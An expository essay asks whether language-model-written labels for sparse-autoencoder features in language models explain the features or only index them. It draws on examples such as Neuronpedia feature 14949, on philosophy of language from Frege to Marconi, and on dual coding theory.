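# Do Natural-Language Labels Explain Neural Features or Only Index Them?

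## What is a neural feature, and how does it get a label in words?

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. Engineers choose its layout and training procedure, and training sets the numbers. Nobody specifies what each number is for, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. A popular approach is to split the network's internal activity into a very large number of variables, called features, and give each one a short English label. Neuronpedia, a public online directory of features, includes the labels "legal representation", "browser developer tools" and "garnishes or decorations", all written by a language model.

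### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each layer of the network produces a list of usually thousands of numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation depends on the token and the text before it, so "bank" has different activations after "river" and after "savings".

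A neuron, the simplest unit to pick out, is a single number in a list. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) use the term only for the numbers in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block, the part that transforms each token separately. They count a neuron as active when its number is above zero.

A direction is a more general unit than a neuron. It is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the activation, and its value for a token is the weighted sum of those numbers. A neuron is a direction with all its weight on one entry. For example, if activations had only two numbers, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would have the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for the activation (3, 4) and 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0 for the activation (4, −3). This direction separates the two activations more clearly than the first neuron does, since that neuron's values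 are 3 and 4.

Many neurons respond to more than one thing, which makes them harder to label. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues show a unit in an image network that responds most strongly to birds and to poles, and they mention another for dog faces and cupcakes.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. The network represents more things than it has neurons, so each thing gets its own direction and the directions overlap slightly. A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand directions at right angles, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Each neuron therefore contributes to many directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They cite Lecomte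 and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemantic neurons could arise even when the network had enough neurons to give each thing its own. Whatever the cause, a short label for a polysemantic neuron has to either list several things or leave some out.

### Splitting an activation into features

The main tool for finding units that a short label might fit is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small second network, which engineers train on the activations of the first. One half, the encoder, turns an activation into a much longer list that is nearly all zeros. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from that list. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, write the two halves as

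$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, a list of $d$ numbers. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of learned weights, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of learned offsets. In the simplest design, the function $f$ replaces every negative result with zero. The output $z$ is a list of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. Its $i$-th entry, $z_i$, is the activity of feature $i$. $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a second table with one column per feature, and each column is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each column by its feature's activity, sums the results, and adds another list of offsets, $b_{\text{dec}}$, to get the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$. For example, if feature 14949 has activity 3 on some token, the decoder adds three times column 14949 to the sum.

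Training lowers the average value, over a large body of text, of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries in $z$, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets how much that sum counts relative to the error. The penalty uses sizes rather than a count of the nonzero entries because, as Barez and colleagues explain, such a count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and training works by following slopes. The SAE could lower this penalty without making $z$ any sparser, by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening every column to compensate. Engineers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each column at one.

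This objective rewards good reconstruction from few parts, and nothing in it refers to English, concepts or what a person would find readable. Many of the resulting features respond to much more uniform inputs than neurons do, and Barez and colleagues report that some of them change the model's behaviour when researchers turn them up or down. But researchers found this out afterwards, feature by feature, and the training does not guarantee it. People also choose the number of features. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 language models, includes dictionaries of about 65,000 and about 262,000 features for the same layer.

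### From activating examples to a label

Large-scale labelling in free text began with vision models. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues took 17,000 neurons from seven image models, collected the image regions on which each neuron was most active, and asked three crowd workers per neuron what the regions had in common. They used the nearly 60,000 answers to train a labelling system, MILAN. It favours wording that is much more likely for a given neuron's regions than for images in general, which penalises phrases that would suit any picture. MILAN still made mistakes, such as leaving cupcakes out of its label for the neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

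In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. GPT-4 predicted the neurons' activity poorly from the vast majority of these labels. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the procedure to SAE features the same year. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) at the research group EleutherAI built an open-source version that could label millions of features.

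The procedure has changed little. Researchers first run the model on a large sample of text and record how active each feature is at each token. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), Bills and colleagues used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, or about 3.8 million tokens in all. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, but even a sample that large contains few examples of rare features. In their dictionaries of 131,000 features per layer for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features fired 200 times or fewer in the sample, and half of those never fired.

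Researchers then choose which activating examples to show the labelling model. GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest peak activations. Paulo and colleagues found that peak examples tend to give specific labels that fit the strongest cases but miss the rest. Examples from the whole range of activation give labels that cover more but can be too broad to mean much. No way of choosing examples is neutral, so the label depends on which one the researchers use.

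The prompt must also show the labelling model which tokens in an example activate the feature. Bills and colleagues listed every token with its activation next to it. EleutherAI leaves the text intact and puts double angle brackets around the active tokens. In one set of examples, the brackets enclose "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most people would guess that the feature responds to idioms, and a language model can produce the same answer. Researchers prompt the model for a short description of the common pattern and use its reply as the label.

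Labellers sometimes get more evidence than that. One of Neuronpedia's current prompts includes 24 tokens of text around each peak and the ten tokens that the feature most strongly promotes as the model's next word. The extra evidence can change the label considerably. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature that got the label "citation numbers" from the older prompt. In every example, the token right after the peak was the number 8. A newer prompt, which lists those following tokens separately, produced the label "say 8".

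The labelling model's replies go into the directory largely unedited. Most are phrases of a few words, but one label on Neuronpedia is the single letter "M". Another runs to hundreds of words because the model returned its working notes instead of an answer. The notes include the instruction to use between 3 and 20 words, and they break off at "Let's reconsider".

Automated labelling is very cheap. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that writing a million labels would cost 160 dollars with the small model GPT-4o mini and 3,400 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features, apparently including a check of each label, would cost 1,300 dollars with Llama 3.1 or 8,500 with Claude, compared with roughly 200,000 for earlier methods. People may well write better labels. Neuronpedia began as a labelling game, and half of the more than 10,000 labels players submitted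 scored higher than GPT-4's. But there are far more features than that to label. By January 2026, Neuronpedia had pages for over 64 million features from the Gemma 3 models alone, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

A directory page usually shows the label next to the activating examples and the promoted tokens, so a careful reader can check the label against them. But most people need the label to find the page. Neuronpedia lets users type in a phrase and find the features whose labels are closest to it in meaning.

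### Feature 14949

Meng and colleagues give an example from a dictionary of about 262,000 features for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. Neuronpedia labels feature 14949 "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but in its activating examples the feature is consistently most active on the word "forever", in all sorts of contexts. The team's own system, which writes labels from a feature's decoder direction without seeing any examples, produced the label "forever".

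Someone who had only the directory's label would probably expect the feature to fire on "eternal", "permanent" and "everlasting", and on mentions of a lasting peace or an enduring friendship. They would have no reason to single out one word. They would probably also expect it not to fire on "this queue is taking forever", which is a complaint about a delay. If the feature tracks the word "forever", though, it should fire on that complaint and much less on the other examples, so the label could mislead its reader about both.

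I would be too quick to call the label false, of course, on this evidence alone.

The word "forever" is related to lasting states. The evidence covers only the feature's strongest activations, and the feature may well respond more weakly to "eternal" and "permanent". Meng and colleagues also chose this case because the two labels differ. The directory's label works well enough for finding the feature, since anyone who searches for eternity should get close to it.

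The label works less well for telling features apart. Feature 27713, in a dictionary for the smaller model Gemma 2 2B, mostly promotes forms of the word "permanent". Neuronpedia lists labels for it from two labelling models: "references to permanence or enduring qualities" and "permanent followed by states or things". A reader comparing the first of these with "lasting, enduring, eternal states" could not tell which belongs to the "forever" feature and which to the "permanent" feature. The second label is more helpful because it contains the word "permanent".

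Before using Neuronpedia's labels as training data, Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features by hand, from a dictionary for layer 31 of the same Gemma 3 model. For 155 of them, the top examples had no coherent pattern, so no short label could have summed them up. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. This is one team's judgement of one dictionary, and others may do better, but the figure is too low to trust a label without checking it.

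### The unit and what it stands for

Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the network and for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal signal that carries information and affects other signals, from the content, which is the thing in the outside world that the signal represents. For feature 14949, the vehicle is a column of the decoder table, together with the number that rises and falls as the model processes text. The index 14949 identifies this vehicle exactly. If the feature has any content, it might be the word "forever", the idea of endless time, or something else, and the label "Lasting, enduring, eternal states" is a guess about it.

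*‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology*, a post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, separates three senses of the word: a property of the input, the pattern of activity that the network uses to represent that property, and the element that an SAE finds. The last two may not match. The team prefers to call the SAE's elements "latents", but most papers on labelling call them features. This report also uses "feature" to mean an internal unit, whether or not it represents anything.

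Some definitions guarantee that every feature has a matching concept. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a feature as a structure whose activity predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A column in an SAE has no such guarantee, and may represent one thing, several things, or nothing in particular. Even a column that represents one clear thing may be hard to label, because the concept may have no natural human description. Barez and colleagues allow for this possibility, and OpenAI listed it among the limits of its method in 2023.

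Lin, who created Neuronpedia, says features are labelled so that "we can quickly understand a latent without having to read its top activations". A more modest claim would be that a label helps a researcher find the right page, and that the researcher then learns what the feature is from the examples there. The two claims need different evidence, and a label could easily help someone find a feature without helping them understand it. For example, someone who reads "lasting, enduring, eternal states" may understand feature 14949, or may only know where to look it up.

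## What must a label do, on theories of meaning, to convey understanding?

Anyone who knows English understands the words "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but understanding feature 14949, which they label, takes something more. Philosophers of language disagree about what that is. Their theories concern words and names, not neural networks, but each implies a standard for judging labels.

### Describing a thing and pointing it out

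In his 1892 essay *On Sense and Reference*, the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but present it differently, and astronomers had to discover that they were the same planet. On this theory, understanding an expression means grasping its sense. As the philosopher Jeff Speaks explains in *Frege's theory of sense*, Frege thought people could do this without knowing the reference.

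Feature 14949 also has more than one description. "Column 14949 of the decoder table" and "the feature whose strongest activations fall on 'forever'" pick out the same thing, but someone had to read the activating examples to find that out. Taken literally, the directory's label, "lasting, enduring, eternal states", refers to things like peace and friendship, and to nothing inside a network. The reader has to turn it into a description of the feature, which could be "the feature that fires on words for lasting states", "the feature that makes the model write about lasting states" or "the feature that represents the idea of lasting". These have different senses and could pick out three different features. A reader can therefore understand every word of a label without having a definite description of the feature.

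Frege also held that a sense determines a reference, so it picks out at most one thing. The label falls short of that standard too, because it would suit a feature for "permanent" just as well. But Frege thought we never have complete knowledge of a reference, which would let us say at once whether any given sense belonged to it. Understanding a feature is likewise a matter of degree.

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures from 1970, Saul Kripke objected that Frege used "sense" both for an expression's meaning and for the way we determine what it refers to. A description can settle what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning. Suppose someone stipulates that one metre is the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain time. "One metre" then stands for that length even in talk about what might have happened, but "the length of the stick" does not, since heat would have made the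 stick longer. So the person can say without contradiction that the stick would not have been one metre long if someone had heated it. If the two phrases were synonyms, that statement would contradict itself.

Labels begin in a similar way. The labelling model is given the passages that most strongly activated a feature in one sample of text, and the choice of sample is as accidental as the temperature of the stick. If the sample had contained only court judgments, the top examples for feature 14949 might have concerned permanent injunctions, and the label would probably have been different even though the feature would have been the same column of numbers.

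The person who fixed the metre as the length of a particular stick knows, without measuring, that the stick is one metre long. In a footnote, Kripke finds it plausible that this person has, in some sense, learned nothing new about the world. Similarly, a researcher who introduces "the forever feature" as a name for whichever feature is most active on "forever" knows automatically that the forever feature is most active on "forever", but does not yet know anything else about it.

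A description used to find something can still be informative about it. Kripke's other example is π, introduced as the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. He thinks this description also fixes the reference of a name without giving a synonym, but π could not have lacked that property, and much of geometry depends on it. A label can likewise both identify a feature and give the most important fact about it. Unlike a stipulation, a label can also be wrong, so it makes a claim that someone can check.

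Some researchers already separate using a label to pick out a feature from using it to explain one. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), a team searched for features by label and then kept the label only as a record of how it had found each one. A language model proposed a new name for each feature from the activating contexts and the pooled labels. Broad genre labels often gave way to names for specific narrative operations, and the team discarded candidates that mostly tracked formatting or metadata. The original labels had fixed which features were meant, as the metre stick fixed which length "metre" refers to. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, apply Frege's and Kripke's distinctions to text that models generate from whole activations.

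### Leaving the application to experts

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on other English speakers who could tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. People who wear gold rings, for example, need the word "gold" but not a method for recognising the metal. He compared many words to steamships, which need a crew, and thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use.

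On this view, it takes very little to use a label correctly. Someone who says "the legal representation feature rose in the third paragraph" can make a true statement about a definite feature without being able to recognise a single case of its activity. Somebody or something must still be able to check such a statement. Botanists can check claims about elms, and anyone can check claims about a feature's activity by running the encoder on the text, which gives the exact value on every token. But the encoder returns only a number. Botanists also know what elms are, and for most features nobody has the equivalent knowledge. Often the only account of what the number indicates is a labelling model's guess, based on a few dozen examples.

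On Putnam's account, one way to teach the word "water" is to point at a glass and say "this liquid is water". The word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass, and finding out what counts as the same may take a great deal of science. In 1750 nobody knew that water was H₂O, so people could have mistaken a different liquid with the same look and taste for water. Showing someone a feature's activating examples is also a kind of pointing. All the top examples of feature 14949 contain "forever", but a further case could count as the same because it contains that word, expresses the same idea, or makes the same continuation likely.

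Water had a common chemical structure to discover, but an SAE feature may have nothing comparable. When a feature's top examples have no coherent pattern, as with most of the features Meng and colleagues checked, more investigation might never reveal a single property that the examples share.

Philosophers still disagree about whether experts determine what an individual speaker means by a word, or only what the word means in the public language. On either view, Putnam could talk about elms even though he couldn't identify one. If understanding a label requires only that ability to use the word, most readers of most labels already understand them.

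### Knowing what follows

Other theories ask more of the speaker. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that, in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. On inferential-role theories, the use that matters is use in reasoning. *Pragmatism Inferentialism and Modality* (Brandom, 2006) quotes the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who wanted a theory that put concepts' "role in reasoning, rather than supposed origin in experience" first. Robert Brandom often uses the example of a parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it does not have the concept, because it cannot conclude that the thing is coloured or that it is not green.

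The British philosopher Michael Dummett divided the use of a word into the grounds for applying it and the consequences of applying it. His example was "Boche", an old insult. The grounds for calling someone a Boche were that the person was German, and the consequence was supposed to be that the person was cruel. Using the word led people to infer cruelty from nationality, although nothing about being German justified that inference.

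The usual labelling procedure supplies a label's grounds but little information about its consequences. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that automated labels for SAE features rest entirely on the texts that activate the feature, and so are independent of how the feature affects the model's behaviour. Prompts that include the tokens the feature promotes are an exception. The prompt in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) does this, but it still makes the activating text the primary evidence and includes a warning that the promoted tokens can be noisy. If those tokens form a tight cluster, such as a single city, the prompt instructs the labelling model to prefer that city to a broader category.

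Readers infer what follows from a label using the word's ordinary English meaning. Suppose a feature fires on passages in novels where one character lies to another, and it is labeled "deception". Those passages may be good grounds for the label. But a reader who sees the feature fire while a model is answering a question will be tempted to conclude that the model is lying, and the passages are no evidence for that.

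### Words that lead only to words

If a word gets its meaning from its links to other words, those links may never reach anything outside language. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised this problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would go from one definition to another without ever finding out what any of the characters stand for. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad's question of how the meaning of a formal system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad directed the question at programs that manipulate symbols by rule. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he was hopeful about a solution and proposed combining such programs with neural networks.

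Dictionaries define words using other words, so a reader must know what some words stand for without looking them up. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) suggests that this knowledge is almost certainly the ability to pick out the things themselves through the senses and action. Once a reader knows enough words this way, they can learn the rest from definitions. The paper also examines how large that starting vocabulary has to be.

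Unlike Harnad's learner, people who read labels already know what a word like "lasting" means. That knowledge connects the word to things like monuments and marriages, but not to a column of numbers. Only evidence about the feature can make that connection, and most of the available evidence is a record of the feature's activity on actual text. Without those examples, a reader could still sort the labels of millions of features by topic, find near-synonyms and classify them, all without discovering whether any label was right.

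### Marconi's two abilities

The philosopher Diego Marconi, in *Lexical Competence* (1997), argued that knowing a word involves two abilities. Inferential competence links words to other words, and lets a speaker define "carrot" or infer that a carrot is a vegetable. Referential competence links words to things, and lets a speaker name a carrot on seeing one or pick it out of a basket. Someone who has read everything about a rare beetle may fail to recognise one, while a child may recognise a carrot but be unable to say much about it.

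Marconi drew support from people with brain damage, who sometimes lose far more of one ability than of the other. The psychologists Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch described H.J.A., a man who had suffered a stroke. He could define a carrot in detail but thought a drawing of one might be some sort of brush. In 1996, Tim Brennen and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in a woman with dementia, who could name pictures of objects and famous faces about which she could give little or no correct information.

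Both kinds of case are open to other explanations. H.J.A. had trouble with vision and did better when he could touch an object, so his injury may have blocked one way of applying the word and left others intact. In the opposite pattern, a patient may fail to define a word she partly understands, because defining a word takes more memory and more fluent speech than naming a picture. In 1998, John Hodges and John Greene looked for naming without knowledge in people with Alzheimer's disease and found that the patients could name a famous face only if they also knew something about the person.

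The cases show that one ability can be damaged much more than the other, though not that either can survive without the other. That first finding is enough for the argument about labels, because it means that skill with the words doesn't prove skill in applying them. A reader of the label "lasting, enduring, eternal states" can produce synonyms immediately, but it takes a separate test to find out whether the same reader can mark the tokens on which feature 14949 fires. The psychologist Allan Paivio made a related distinction between verbal and non-verbal codes in memory.

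### Renaming the feature

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", he wrote, "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. Melanie Mitchell quotes the passage in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

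Feature labels are less wishful than McDermott's examples. A programmer can choose the name "UNDERSTAND" before the program has done anything, whereas a labelling model is at least given examples of what the feature has done. The renaming test still applies to them. If the "lasting, enduring, eternal states" feature is renamed G14949, we still know that it is a certain column in a certain dictionary and that its strongest activations in one sample fell on the word "forever". Renaming removes the expectations about peace and friendship that the label raised, but nobody had checked them, so no knowledge is lost.

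The test is more useful when more depends on the label. Suppose an auditor writes of the imaginary deception feature, "The deception feature was active while the model advised the customer." After renaming, this becomes "G7, which is active on stories about people lying, was active while the model advised the customer." The renamed sentence is consistent with the model lying to the customer, but also with the customer mentioning being swindled.

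Mitchell extends the complaint to benchmarks that researchers name after the skills they hope to measure. In interpretability, Ronge and colleagues quote an early SAE paper that used "interpretability score" for the correlation between a feature's actual activity and the activity a language model predicted from the label. If the paper had called the score a correlation, fewer readers would have taken a high score to mean that somebody understood the feature.

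### What a true label would add

A code like G14949 is safe because nobody can conclude anything from it, but that is also the best argument against using one. An ordinary word comes with a network of inferences, so if it is true of the feature in the right way, the reader can make many predictions at once.

One experiment shows how labels can help someone predict a model's behavior. Šekrst and Geld describe how Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Somebody who knew the labels "Texas" and "California" could have predicted that answer by remembering the state capitals, but somebody who had only the features' index numbers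 could not. The labels also suggest what should happen if the question is about the largest city, the governor or the time zone, even if none of these appears in the activating examples. One complication, which Šekrst and Geld point out, is that the features belonged to a substitute network that the researchers had trained to imitate Claude. The changed answer did come from Claude itself.

The reply is that these further inferences hold for Texas, the state. Whether they also hold for the feature depends on the network, and the experiment tested only the inference about capitals. Swapping the features might also change the model's answer for the largest city from Houston to Los Angeles, or it might have no effect because the model answers that question in some other way.

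There is reason to expect some of the inferences to fail. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) reports the philosopher Florian Boge's proposal that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which function like concepts in certain contexts but lack the concepts' other relations. Freiesleben also explains how several concepts can fit the same examples. If basketballs are the only orange things in a set of pictures, a direction that separates the basketball pictures from the rest may stand for orange rather than basketballs. Williams and colleagues raise the same difficulty for theories of content, which must explain why a representation stands for cats and not for cat-shaped things.

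Researchers do not have to test every inference separately. Freiesleben compares learning a concept to a child learning to add. A child has learned addition if she can solve a series of moderately difficult problems she has never seen before, without having to add every pair of numbers. She may have learned it only in part, and fail when the numbers are negative. Researchers can come to trust a label in the same way, if the predictions they draw from it are correct in a varied set of new cases. Until then, the inferences are hypotheses. A single word that suggests many hypotheses is useful, but the reader does not yet know which ones are true. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic researchers have themselves recommended treating automated labels as hypotheses.

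### When does a part of a model represent a concept?

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a learned concept. The first, coactivation, is that the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve common addition problems without it.

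He then applies the conditions to earlier claims about single units in image networks, and finds the evidence weak. In a 2017 study, Bau and colleagues compared the region of an image where people saw a concept with the region where a unit was active. They scored each match by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered. A unit counted as matching a concept at a score of 0.04, which two regions of equal size reach when they share about 8% of their area. Even the best units the study showed scored no more than about 0.3. In one network, up to 37 units matched the concept "airplane".

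The evidence on functional role comes from a follow-up study that removed units. Accuracy on the affected class fell by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably make little difference. The results don't establish this, since removing any one of several redundant units can have little effect even when removing all of them would have a large one. His evidence also concerns the built-in units of image networks, and researchers turned to SAEs partly because such units were hard to interpret. The conditions themselves apply to any part of a model, and Ronge and colleagues adopt them as a working hypothesis for SAE features.

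As Freiesleben words it, the coactivation condition requires a part to be active when the concept is present but does not require it to be inactive when the concept is absent, so a part that was active on everything would meet it. A useful label has to be right both when the concept is present and when it is absent.

Ronge and colleagues also state the other condition slightly differently, requiring that manipulating a feature change the corresponding concept in the output. But in the Dallas experiment, the answers were "Austin" and "Sacramento", neither of which is the name of a state. Texas was an intermediate step between the question and the answer, so someone who looked only for more or less talk of Texas could have missed the effect.

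### Five tests for a label

Freiesleben's conditions concern the network, but understanding belongs to the reader and has to show in what the reader can do. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, makes this point about people in general. We cannot inspect other speakers' minds when they say "Paris", so we judge that they are referring to Paris because they can tell cases apart, accept corrections, explain how things are related and recognise the topic when it comes up again. The same approach gives five things a reader might be able to do with a label.

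1. Find the feature. The reader searches for a topic and arrives at the right page, or uses the label to tell a colleague which feature to look at. Kripke's reference-fixing description does this much. The label need not even be true. As the philosopher Keith Donnellan observed, "the man drinking a martini" can direct a listener to the right man when his glass contains only water.

2. Recognise new instances. Given text that the labelling model never saw, the reader marks the tokens on which the feature will fire and leaves the others alone. This is Marconi's referential competence, with the feature in place of the carrot, and Freiesleben's coactivation with the gap closed.

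3. Tell the feature from similar ones. A reader who has the labels of several related features can work out which label goes with which pattern of activity. Putnam would have failed this test with elms and beeches, although he would have done well at telling either of them from a lamp post.

4. Predict the effect of changing the feature. The reader says how the model's output will differ if someone raises, lowers or removes the feature's activity. This covers Dummett's consequences and Freiesleben's functional role.

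5. Place the feature in the model's computation. The reader says which earlier features make it active and which later ones depend on it. In the Dallas case, that means saying that the mention of Dallas activates the Texas feature and that the Texas feature leads on to "Austin".

A reader can predict some effects of changing a feature without knowing the feature's place in the model. If a model had one feature for Texas and another that only promoted the word "Austin", raising either could make the model answer "Austin" to a question about a state capital. A reader who confused the two features would still predict that answer correctly. A question about the state's largest city would distinguish them, because the Texas feature should favour "Houston" while the other would still favour "Austin".

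A label that passes only the first test is an index. Indexes are useful, but passing that test is no evidence of passing the others. A label might also fail the first test and pass the others, if it is accurate and serves readers very well once they have it, but its unusual wording keeps it from turning up in anyone's search.

In the last four tests, the reader must work from the label without seeing the activating examples. Otherwise the examples might deserve the credit.

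## What does dual coding theory say about labels without examples?

The psychologist Allan Paivio proposed dual coding theory in 1971 to explain why people remember words better when they form mental images of what the words describe. His theory of human memory and thought distinguishes linking a word to other words from linking it to the thing it stands for. Someone who reads a feature's label without seeing the examples that activate the feature may be able to make only the first kind of link.

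### Words, images and the links between them

In Paivio's theory, the mind has one system for language and another for everything else. The language system stores words and phrases as units called logogens. The other system stores units called imagens, from which people form mental images. The images need not be visual. Examples in *Dual Coding Theory and Education* (Clark and Paivio, 1991) include the sound of a school bell, the action of pressing keys and the feeling of a clenched jaw.

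The two systems store things differently. Words are arbitrary, so "book" and "livre" can stand for the same object without resembling it or each other, while an image of a book resembles a book. People also take in words one after another, but a single image can show a whole classroom at once.

TECFA's *Dual Coding Theory (A. Paivio)*, a reference page from the University of Geneva, lists three kinds of processing. Representational processing directly activates a unit in the verbal or nonverbal system. For example, the printed word "carrot" activates its logogen, and the sight of a carrot activates its imagen. Referential processing crosses between the two systems, so that the word brings up an image or the image brings up the name. Associative processing stays within one system, so that "carrot" brings up "vegetable", or the sight of a Bunsen burner brings up the smell of gas. Marconi's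 inferential competence is close to association between words, and his referential competence is close to referential processing.

Experience creates the links between the systems. Clark and Paivio note that the word "Scud" meant little to most people until the Gulf War.

### Evidence from memory experiments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dual Coding and Common Coding Theories of Memory* explains that a word that evokes an image leaves two linked traces, one in the verbal system and one in the imagery system, and a person can recall the word from either. If each trace had an independent 50% chance of surviving until the test, at least one would survive 75% of the time.

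Concrete words should benefit most, because they have stronger links to images than abstract words. Clark and Paivio contrast concrete words like "book" and "blackboard" with abstract ones like "ability" and "success". In 1965 Paivio had students learn pairs of nouns, then gave them the first noun of each pair as a cue for the second. The students recalled the most when both nouns were concrete and the least when both were abstract. In mixed pairs, they did better when the concrete noun was the cue.

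Dual coding theory predicts that people remember pictures better than words, because they usually name a picture to themselves but don't always form an image for a word. In 1967 Roger Shepard had people look through about 600 words, sentences or pictures and then pick out the ones they had seen from pairs of old and new items. The median score was 90% for words, 88% for sentences and 98% for pictures. This fits the theory, but pictures may also be easier to recognize simply because they differ from one another more than words do.

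The Stanford Encyclopedia considers interference between tasks perhaps the most direct support for dual coding theory. In a 1968 experiment, Lee Brooks asked people to memorise a block capital letter, then go round its corners from memory and say whether each was at the very top or bottom. They took about 11 seconds when they answered aloud and 28 when they pointed to printed answers. When they instead went through a memorised sentence and judged whether each word was a noun, they took about 14 seconds aloud and 10 by pointing. People were slower when remembering and answering were both verbal or both spatial, as one would expect if the mind has a separate system for each.

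### One code, or a missing context

Many psychologists doubted that memory needs two codes. When Paivio began, the usual view was that people remember in inner speech. By the mid-1970s, many researchers preferred a single abstract code, similar to the data structures in a computer program, in which the word "carrot" and a picture of a carrot would produce the same sort of record. Having only one format makes this theory simpler in one way, but Paivio replied that it then needs more kinds of mental process. The dispute is still open.

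Critics have also asked what separates the verbal code from the imagery code. Paivio himself thought that the units of the verbal code were a kind of image of how words sound or how it feels to say them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Issues in Dual Coding Theory* suggests distinguishing the codes by whether an image represents the thing it is an image of. A mental image of the Eiffel Tower does, but the imagined sound of the words "Eiffel Tower" normally represents the tower rather than the sound.

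Another rival, the context availability account, explains the advantage of concrete words without appealing to images. On this view, "ability" is harder than "carrot" because it is harder to think of a situation in which the word would come up. In 1983 Paula Schwanenflugel and Edward Shoben found that people read abstract sentences more slowly than concrete ones, but that the difference disappeared when a paragraph of relevant context came first. Because they measured reading speed rather than memory, their finding doesn't refute Paivio's own results, but it does suggest that context causes some of the advantage that seems to come from images.

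### What the theory suggests about labels

Nobody seems to have tested dual coding theory on feature labels, so anything it implies about them is an inference. A label alone will mostly make the reader think of other words. "Lasting, enduring, eternal states" may also bring up an image, perhaps of a mountain or a tomb, but that image will come from the reader's own experience, not from anything that activated feature 14949.

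A more concrete label doesn't solve this. "Garnishes or decorations" easily evokes a sprig of parsley, which may well make the label easier to remember. But that image comes from the reader's memory of meals and is no evidence about the network. Readers could easily feel that they understand the garnish feature better than the eternity feature when they know equally little about both.

With a vision model, examples could provide the missing connection between a label and images. Someone who sees the label for the dog-face neuron next to the image regions that activated it can match the phrase to those regions, and will also notice the cupcakes that MILAN's label left out.

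Dual coding theory fits language models less well, because their activating examples are themselves text. Readers can picture what a passage describes, but the feature may depend on something they can't picture. For feature 14949, readers apparently have to recognise the word "forever" itself, whereas they normally attend to what a word means. One could stretch the theory to cover this, since Paivio counted words as a kind of image, but it would then no longer predict much.

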